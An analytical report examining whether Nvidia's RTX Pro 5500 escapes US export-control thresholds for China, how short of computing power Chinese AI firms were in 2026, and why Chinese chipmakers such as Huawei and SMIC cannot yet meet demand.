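MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. Chip companies count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) on a datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. Because the score is weighted by bit length, a chip that does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both, so a company can't lower its score by quoting the speed for larger numbers. If the scores differ, the highest one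 counts.

Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero if engineers arrange a model's parameters in a certain pattern, and this doubles their advertised speed. The doubled figure is common in marketing, but the BIS formula counts only the speed without this shortcut, so a datasheet figure that includes it has to be halved.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, whatever its purpose. Below 4,800, the treatment depends on whether the company designs or markets the chip for data centres. If it does, BIS also looks at performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops companies from getting around the limit by selling many small, efficient chips. The GB202 measures about 750 square millimetres, which leads to the following results:

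| TPP of a GB202 card | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless an exception applies |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Licence or, for the lower scores, prior notice to BIS | Outside this control |
| Below 2,400 | Outside this control | Outside this control |

The exception in the top row may let companies export products such as powerful gaming cards to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, licence exceptions may be available for chips at or above 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters to China must notify BIS in advance, and BIS can then require a licence.

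A second limit applies to memory bandwidth. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had required it, by letter, to get a licence before selling China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 1,400 GB/s threshold comes from press reports about those restrictions and is not part of the TPP rule.

### Does the card fall below the threshold?

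The RTX Pro 5500 is 2 GB/s below the bandwidth limit, exactly as the RTX Pro 6000D was. This was probably deliberate. The next card down, the RTX Pro 5000, reaches 1,344 GB/s over a 384-bit memory connection, or 28 gigabits per second per wire, according to Nvidia's (2026) datasheet. PNY, one of Nvidia's hardware partners, lists a 416-bit connection for the RTX Pro 5500, which at the same speed per wire would reach 1,456 GB/s and exceed the limit. Nvidia therefore seems to have slowed the memory by about 4 per cent. Lilly suggested that PNY's figure might be a typing error for 448 bits, in which case the slowdown is about 11 per cent.

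The TPP is harder to establish because Nvidia is not known to have published the card's "AI TOPS", the speed figure it gives for similar cards. On the RTX Pro 5000 datasheet, AI TOPS means 4-bit operations with the zero-skipping shortcut. The TPP is half that figure, to exclude the shortcut, multiplied by four, for the 4-bit operations. Nvidia lists 4,000 AI TOPS for the RTX Pro 6000, so that card's TPP is 8,000.

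| Card | CUDA cores | AI TOPS | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 14,080 | 2,064 | 4,128 |
| RTX 5090D V2 (gaming card for China) | 21,760 | 2,375 | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 3,352 | 6,704 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 24,064 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500, scaled by core count | 21,760 | About 3,190 to 3,620 | About 6,400 to 7,200 |

The low estimate for the RTX Pro 5500 assumes the same AI speed per core as the RTX Pro 5000, and the high estimate assumes the same as the RTX Pro 6000. The RTX 5090, which has as many cores as the RTX Pro 5500, falls between the two estimates. On any of these assumptions, the RTX Pro 5500 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by a third to a half, so its sale to China needs a licence or an exception.

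The press has described the card differently. Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* calls it "export-compliant", and its *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* calls it "export-friendly". An older Built In explainer, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, says Nvidia could offer its RTX Pro series in China. This cannot be true of the whole series, because the RTX Pro 6000 far exceeds both the TPP threshold and the bandwidth limit.

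The RTX 5090D V2 suggests how the label could still be correct for the RTX Pro 5500. It has as many CUDA cores as the RTX 5090 but 29 per cent less AI speed, which puts its TPP at 4,750. Most AI calculations run on separate units called tensor cores, which Nvidia can slow down without removing CUDA cores. A similar restriction on the RTX Pro 5500 would bring its TPP below 4,800 without changing any specification on the product page. Tom's Hardware wrote that the RTX Pro 5500 performs comparably to the RTX 5090, but it appears to have inferred this from the core count. The two cards could also be equally good at graphics and differ only in AI speed.

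The most likely explanation is that Nvidia restricted the card's AI speed, since bringing the bandwidth just under one US limit would have gained it little if the card still exceeded another. The restriction probably applies to all RTX Pro 5500s, because with a separate version for China, Nvidia could have left the memory at full speed everywhere else. Nvidia may instead have reused the RTX Pro 6000D's memory design to save effort, in which case the bandwidth is weaker evidence of its plans for the new card. An independent test of the tensor cores would show whether their speed is restricted.

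Such a restriction would slow text generation only a little, because memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck. It would slow processing long prompts more, because the chip can process many tokens at once and computing power becomes the limit. For a 100,000-token prompt and a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, eight cards would need at least 0.7 seconds with the restriction and 0.5 seconds without it.

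### Workstation or data centre?

With a TPP just under 4,800, the card would fall outside the control only if Nvidia does not design or market it for data centres. At a TPP of 4,750, for example, its performance density would be 6.3, above the 5.92 at which BIS requires a licence for data-centre chips of this size.

The card is called a "Workstation Edition" and has four display connectors, which a data centre doesn't need. But Nvidia says it made the card for rack-mounted workstations, to speed up AI agents, physical simulation and graphics, according to *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). A rack-mounted workstation is a powerful computer that sits in a server rack while its user works elsewhere. Engineering firms and film studios buy such machines, but a rack of them looks much like a small data centre from the outside.

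The test concerns how the seller designs and markets the card, so a customer can put a workstation card in a data centre without automatically changing its status. Still, orders from three internet companies for more than three million cards, mainly for inference, make it somewhat harder to describe this as a workstation card. If Nvidia's sales staff promoted the card to ByteDance for running chatbots, BIS could reasonably regard that as marketing for data centres. BIS is not known to have taken this view.

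### Could a licence or a new rule explain it?

Nvidia might instead have a licence, or have used the exception that requires prior notice, but neither is known to have happened. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, it also announced or negotiated a share of the revenue, and no similar arrangement has been reported for this card. Nvidia could still have used the exception by notifying BIS without announcing it publicly.

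The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 exports may not cover the RTX Pro 5500. The rule offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains. The RTX Pro 5500 is well within both limits. But the rule covers only semiconductors that were on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, and Nvidia unveiled this card eight months later. Nvidia could argue that the card's GB202 chip had been on sale in other products since early 2025.

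That route's conditions would also be awkward for a card in short supply. The exporter must certify that there is enough of the product in the United States and that making it for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance, and the recipient must show adequate security procedures. If the RTX Pro 5500 falls outside the licensing rules, none of these conditions apply.

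The latest rule change does not explain the "export-compliant" label either. On 19 November BIS introduced controls on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new TPP thresholds for individual chips in its summary of the changes, and the press was already using the label a month earlier.

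The November rule makes the card's classification more important. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of controlled chips. Without a restriction on its AI speed, the RTX Pro 5500 would count towards this total, and about 1,700 to 1,900 cards would reach it. If the card is outside the chip controls, it does not count, and Chinese companies could rent any number of them abroad. Taking delivery of controlled chips abroad would not avoid the need for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that exporters already need one to send advanced chips to firms headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. US rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China.

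The Commerce Department is not known to have commented on the RTX Pro 5500. Its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the card. Nvidia can probably sell it to China without a licence if its AI speed is restricted and BIS accepts it as a workstation product. Washington could still change this before most of the cards ship in 2027, and could do so without publishing a rule, as it did with the H20 letter.

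## How short of computing power are Chinese AI firms?

Liu said Chinese AI companies lacked the computing power they needed for chatbots and agents, and this has become the usual explanation for the ministry's signal. The RTX Pro 5500 is little use for training large models, so a shortage explains the signal only if the companies lacked chips for inference. Their inference work grew enormously in 2026, but they kept up with much of that growth, and the strongest evidence of a shortage is for training.

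### Demand in tokens

ByteDance's Doubao models handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). By June it was above 180 trillion, more than ten times the figure a year earlier. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, said growth showed no sign of slowing, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Growth had slowed in percentage terms, because Doubao added about 60 trillion daily tokens in each of the two quarters. A shortage of chips could have caused the slowdown, but so could demand growing normally from a larger base.

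The business news outlet Yicai reported that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI work assistant, was using more than 100 trillion tokens a day by mid-November and that the product's annualised revenue had passed $500 million (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

On 22 September, five days before Liu's story appeared, Alibaba said the number of customers using its model service had grown sixfold in a year, according to IT168's *阿里千问AI平台全面升级模型服务、Agent服务、AI应用* (2026).

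| Service | Date | Tokens per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao | December 2025 | About 60 trillion (implied) |
| Doubao | March 2026 | More than 120 trillion |
| Doubao | June 2026 | More than 180 trillion |
| Chinese models on OpenRouter | 7–13 September 2026 | About 8.7 trillion |
| WorkBuddy | November 2026 | More than 100 trillion |

Developers use OpenRouter to access models from many companies. Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens there in the week of 7 September, nearly three times the American models' total, according to *AI周报|中国大模型调用量连续20周超美国；第二代豆包手机开售* (郑, 2026). That is about a twentieth of Doubao's volume in June. It is also a poor measure of the load on chips in China, because foreign data centres can run open Chinese models too.

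Token counts are a poor guide to how much computing the companies need. Video generation uses tokens very heavily, and *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, names it as the main driver of China's total of 140 trillion tokens a day. Agents also inflate the count because they typically resend their whole history to the model at every step, but the server can reuse most of its earlier calculations instead of repeating them.

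At 100 trillion tokens a day, WorkBuddy's revenue of $500 million a year comes to about 1.4 US cents per million tokens. ByteDance charges 1.2 yuan (about 18 cents) per million for Doubao 2.1 Pro even when it can reuse earlier work. Most of WorkBuddy's tokens are therefore probably repeated text, free usage or the output of small models.

The number of chips needed also depends heavily on how many tokens the models read and how many they write. Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day is about 2.1 billion a second. If its model used 32 billion parameters per token and ran on servers with eight RTX Pro 5500s each, a server could read at most about 140,000 tokens a second. At that rate, about 120,000 cards could handle the whole volume if every token were part of a prompt. Writing is far slower. If each server wrote 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, producing the same volume would take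 more than eight million cards. The real need would lie somewhere in between, so the volume alone is not enough to determine whether ByteDance had the chips it needed.

### What the companies spent and how they bought

Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier and above a forecast of 55.4 billion, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba spent 50.5 billion, up 60 per cent from a year earlier but down about 25 per cent from the previous quarter's 67.8 billion, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

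Some of this spending bought no extra capacity. Alibaba attributed its increase in capital spending to faster expansion of computing power, but also to higher prices for chip components, a greater number of ordinary processors for agents, and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

ByteDance is privately owned, so its spending is harder to establish. Sacra's *Doubao Fuels ByteDance AI Buildout* reports a preliminary plan to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, roughly half of it on AI chips and other semiconductors. Tencent spent more than that in the first nine months of the year, so ByteDance may well have raised its plan since.

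Heavy spending proves that companies expect demand, but not that they are short of chips. Tencent's purchasing terms are more informative. Its payments in the second and third quarters were abnormally high because of prepayments, and it has signed long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Buyers usually pay early when suppliers have plenty of other customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that equipment was expensive in 2026 and 2027 and that he expected prices to fall sharply in 2028, 郑 reported. Tencent is spending record sums now despite expecting much lower prices in two years, so it must want the capacity badly or fear that it won't be able to buy later.

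Alibaba's results for the quarter in which the ministry sent its signal suggest that any shortage of chips did not stop its cloud business from growing faster. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent from a year earlier, up from 45 per cent growth in the previous quarter. The strain was more visible in its costs. Its AI laboratory and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan, three times as much as a year earlier, which the company blamed on greater investment in AI and the rising cost of inference for its Qwen app, 饶 reported.

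### Signs of rationing

Companies with too few chips for inference would have to turn some work away, delay it or charge more for it. Alibaba's September announcements partly fit this pattern. According to IT168, the company began selling reserved capacity for eight hours at night, alongside a faster service that generates text at 1.5 to 2 times the normal speed. A separate night-time product makes sense when servers are full by day and partly idle after midnight. Electricity companies sell cheap night-time power for the same reason without being short of power overall, so this is evidence of crowded peak hours but only weak evidence of an overall shortage.

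ByteDance's prices are evidence against a severe shortage. In June it launched Doubao 2.1 Pro at 6 yuan per million tokens read and 30 yuan per million written, and said the overall cost was nearly 80 per cent lower than that of Anthropic's leading models, according to 证券时报. A company that had to turn customers away could normally charge more. But ByteDance may have kept prices low to win market share, and it can also ration access in ways that outsiders would not notice.

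ByteDance's own apps seem to use most of its tokens. Its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5 per cent of the 1,944 trillion tokens that models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, an average of 2.6 trillion a day for Volcano Engine. Doubao's total was already somewhere below 18 trillion a day by mid-2025. If the rest came mainly from ByteDance's own products, the company could shorten answers or switch users to a smaller model at busy times without announcing it.

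### What prices can show

The price of an eight-card H200 server tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, the most striking sign of scarcity. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, according to AsiaOne. Both figures come from one person and are asking prices, so actual sale prices may have been lower.

The H200 price shows that at least some sellers expected buyers to pay that much, but not how many servers buyers wanted. Demand was only one reason the price rose. Beijing was restricting supply, with customs checks at the ports and about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Sellers in an unofficial market also charge for the risk of losing their goods. The price could therefore have risen a great deal even if demand had stayed the same.

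Companies that pay more than $100,000 for an H200 mainly want it for training. A company that only wants to run a finished model has much cheaper choices, including Chinese chips. The buyers who pay this much probably need the fast links between chips or want to run their existing training software without changes.

Demand for two very similar Nvidia cards, a year apart, is a better measure of the shortage of computing power for inference. The RTX Pro 5500 matches the RTX Pro 6000D in memory and bandwidth and costs about 60 per cent more, yet planned purchases rose from tens of thousands of the older card to more than three million of the new one. Those orders may greatly overstate what the companies need, and part of the change may reflect Beijing's attitude or the cheaper gaming cards on sale in 2025. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain without a much tighter supply of inference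 chips.

### Unofficial imports

Chinese companies had more Nvidia computing power than official approvals imply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That is between 750,000 and 1 million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Beijing had let in only about 10,000 H200s for each of several companies.

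The public part of the estimate starts from trade statistics. The value of servers that China recorded as coming from Taiwan was 75 times the value that Taiwan recorded shipping to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through another country appears only in the Chinese figure. To judge how many of the servers contained AI chips, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of some of this trade by the number of units. The average was between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. They concluded that at least $11 billion of AI hardware had entered China through other countries in 2026.

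The method has weaknesses. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. An average price can't identify the chip inside a server, and customs officers might count a whole rack of cheaper machines as one unit. The public data also support only part of the headline figure. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or about 220,000 chips if each server has eight, and those chips would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The remaining gigawatt or more must come from earlier years or from private data, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and outsiders cannot check.

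SemiAnalysis's $11 billion estimate is still believable, because the Financial Times found at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, when demand was much lower. If the true total is even half the estimate, unofficial imports brought in far more Nvidia computing power than Beijing's H200 approvals did. These imports probably eased the shortage for whoever could get the chips, though at a high price.

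### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by remotely renting time on machines in foreign data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). China Money Network, citing Reuters, reported on 13 November that Chinese AI companies had increasingly tried to rent chips this way. Neither account gives the total amount rented.

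Renting computing power abroad suits training better than inference. Nearly all the communication in a training run takes place inside the data centre, and the company only has to copy the finished model home. If a chatbot for users in China runs abroad, every request has to leave the country and every answer has to come back, which slows responses and may conflict with Chinese rules on moving personal data. Foreign data centres therefore probably helped the companies more with training than with their domestic chatbots, although ByteDance could use them to serve its customers outside China.

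US policy still left room for this in September. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) restated that shipments to Chinese companies abroad require a licence, but added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop.

### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed that with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The main duty falls on anyone who exports or re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data centre.

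Data-centre operators must also get a licence when they take on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to apply for and obtain a licence, or may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. This exemption presumably matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system.

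A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

Morrison Foerster explains that a volume of chips counts as significant above 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200s, whether they are in one data centre or across several that share their work. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter used for each token of training text, so a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would finish in almost four months. A company could therefore train a model of that size slowly within the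 limit, but would need a licence to train a much larger one or run many experiments at once.

The rule cannot explain the ministry's signal, which Liu reported more than seven weeks earlier. Chinese officials might have expected tighter controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and others had pushed for action for months, according to TechSpot. But there is no known evidence that the ministry acted on that expectation. The rule is much more likely to have increased interest in the card afterwards. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues.

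Executives' most direct complaints about supply came after BIS released the rule on 15 November, so they are weak evidence of how short of computing power firms were in September. On 18 November Lau said that all Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power, whether they rented or built abroad, that training would suffer, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to appear. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, reportedly said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing power. In September Alibaba had expected to operate more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Wu also set a target of 30 to 45 per cent for cloud revenue growth in the coming year, down from the 53 per cent just achieved, and cited the new export rules and uncertain supplies.

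### Inference or training?

Tencent's managers distinguished sharply between the two kinds of work. Lau said the domestic supply chain could fully support inference because Tencent's models were so efficient. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than he would have imagined a year earlier, 郑 reported. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

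If they were right, the usual explanation for the ministry's signal is wrong, because companies with enough Chinese chips for inference would not need an Nvidia card that is good for little else. But their orders are better evidence than their remarks. News that Tencent had ordered the RTX Pro 5500, apparently mainly for inference, came only a month before Lau spoke. Executives of Chinese companies also have good reason to praise domestic chips in public, and Alibaba designs its own. Lau may have meant only that Tencent could keep its current services running on Chinese chips, in which case it could still want many more chips for agents, or cheaper ones.

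The scarcity of training chips is easier to establish. H200 prices and Tencent's warning of a delay both suggest it, and Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities. However, Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports Alibaba's statement that it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. It is unclear whether this covers the whole training run or only some stages, and state media had an obvious interest in the story.

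In September 2026, Chinese companies were probably short of chips for both training and inference. Good training chips were scarce and very expensive inside China, though companies could still rent them abroad. Companies had enough inference chips to keep their services running and growing quickly, but they wanted far more, especially for agents, and were willing to pay well for them. This shortage was milder than the one in training, but it was the only one the RTX Pro 5500 could do much to relieve. The inference shortage would give the ministry a reason to let in an Nvidia card only if Chinese factories could not supply enough inference chips themselves.

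## Why can Chinese chipmakers not yet meet the demand?

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, sells every one it can make. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that future sales would depend more on how many Ascend chips Huawei could supply than on how hard it promoted them, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). Xu expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps a little later. Huawei has an interest in making its chips sound popular, but a company that wanted Beijing to keep Nvidia out would have little reason to say publicly that it could not meet demand itself.

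### How Beijing promotes domestic chips

Little of Beijing's policy on AI chips is in public documents. In June 2026 the industry ministry published guidelines on AI and telecommunications, with 17 tasks and goals up to 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines* (2026). The article focuses on networks and computing power. An outside researcher, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, linked the guidelines to domestic chips, saying that better infrastructure would help China's own hardware and software develop.

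Two anonymous sources told Reuters in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips, which is the strictest known rule. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the rule could affect many private companies. One private developer had already put a project in the north-west on hold. The sources did not say which agency had issued the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide.

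In June 2026, the NDRC was still drafting a much larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. At least 80 per cent of the technology, including the accelerators, would be domestic. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom could run most of the centres. These details come from Bloomberg, as cited in PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that the plan would squeeze out Nvidia and its American rival AMD.

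The data centre network would also need a lot of Chinese chips. If half the money were spent on accelerators and 80 per cent of those were Chinese, it would need about $24 billion of domestic chips a year. That is twice the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Limited Chinese production could therefore make it hard to meet the plan's target of linking the centres by 2028, as James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

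State money supports both chip buyers and chip factories. Reuters reviewed government tenders and counted more than $100 billion of public money for AI data centres since 2021, Free Malaysia Today reported. The third phase of China's national semiconductor fund, which invests in chip companies, began in 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion).

A requirement to buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones is the least certain of these policies. MLex reported a required ratio of Chinese to imported chips for the H200, but no ratio is known for the RTX Pro 5500.

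### Making the processor

To make processors, a factory uses light to print a pattern onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, then etches it. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Smaller transistors allow more computing power per die. US export controls stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced printing machines, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and creates more chances for error.

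SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die. Larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw, so their yield, the share of dies that work, is lower. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12 per cent.

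This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950. Like the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, it combines two compute dies. The table applies the defect rate from Epoch AI's example to both chips.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area of each compute die | About 665 mm² | About 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
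| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Two-die processors per wafer | About 7 | About 25 |

On these assumptions, SMIC gets more than three times as many processors from each wafer. Real yields could be lower. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) put the N+3 yield at around 20 per cent, which would give about 14 Ascend 950s per wafer.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline case, Ascend chips would use at most 20,000 of them a month. With a yield of 20 per cent, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.4 million Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026.

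So either something other than wafers is holding Huawei back, or SMIC's usable capacity is much smaller than the forecast total. The forecast covers every process of the 7-nanometre class or better, and N+3 may account for only a small part. Most Chinese designers rely on the older and more dependable N+2. TrendForce lists Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin as competitors for the same N+2 lines. Tom's Hardware noted that phone chips also need this capacity. SMIC cannot easily add lines because it has trouble importing critical equipment and spare parts, and switching to Chinese tools has made production less stable.

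SMIC is also slow. JPMorgan analysts estimated that it takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into chips and another two to package them and assemble the modules, according to 3DTested. TSMC needs about three months in all for similar processes. If SMIC had started extra wafers on 27 September 2026, the day Liu's story appeared, customers would have received finished accelerators in late May 2027. Nvidia was promising commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 from the first quarter.

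### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to grind the dies thin, stack eight or more of them and connect them vertically. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so even if 97 per cent of layers were good, only 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US controls from December 2024 stopped such companies from selling HBM to China. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks in advance. Epoch AI assumes most of these went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

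CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to replace these imports. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But in late November 2026 no Chinese memory company was making HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

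Huawei is due to present a paper on a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A good design would help only if a Chinese factory could produce it in quantity.

HBM matters less for the Ascend 950PR, the Chinese chip that most resembles Nvidia's card. The 950PR probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers the memory type partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The design suits prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt, because slow memory matters less there than when the model generates its answer. Huawei seems to be saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, another version of the chip, which has 4 terabytes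 per second (TB/s) of bandwidth compared with the 950PR's 1.6.

A shortage of HBM therefore cannot directly explain a shortage of the 950PR. Yet Xu said in September that the quantity on the market was still fairly small, although the chip had been in mass production since early in the year. Asked which stage of production held Ascend back, Xu did not single one out, but said China's bottlenecks were much the same as the world's because nobody had prepared for such a surge in demand. Xu added that makers of memory and optical parts were charging high prices because supplies were so short. The most likely causes of the 950PR shortage are low N+3 yields and the eight-month production cycle, but a shortage of ordinary memory could also have contributed.

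### Packaging and links between chips

In packaging, a factory puts the compute dies and memory on a base with fine wiring and seals them into one unit. China is relatively strong at this because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But a failed package wastes the working parts inside it. A 910C needs eight of the stockpiled memory stacks, so 13 million stacks could supply about 1.6 million chips. If 80 per cent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the number falls to 1.3 million.

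Huawei compensates for its weaker processors by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, which can all exchange data with each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does this with 384 chips, though at less than half the speed per chip. Xu said Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 such systems, which would contain nearly 400,000 chips.

Huawei's next system, planned for the end of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, slightly more than a chip in a current Nvidia rack. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot build a network that lets thousands of chips communicate at full speed at once. Data for a distant chip must pass through several shared connections, which may be congested. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements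 that would show how well this works.

The next system is built around the Ascend 960. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the system can train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The parts that turn electrical signals into light are about 5 centimetres from the processor. Mounting them closer would save some copper wiring, but Xu said Huawei's approach cost nearly 40 per cent less and that a broken optical part would not also ruin the AI chip.

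Huawei's smallest disadvantage, at least on paper, is probably in the links between its chips. But these links cannot make up for a shortage of chips, because a system that relies on them needs more chips to do the same work.

### Software and what users report

Software can change a chip's useful output several-fold. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Far fewer companies have tuned their programs for Huawei's CANN software than for Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's Ascend chips are likely to fall further short of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's chips do.

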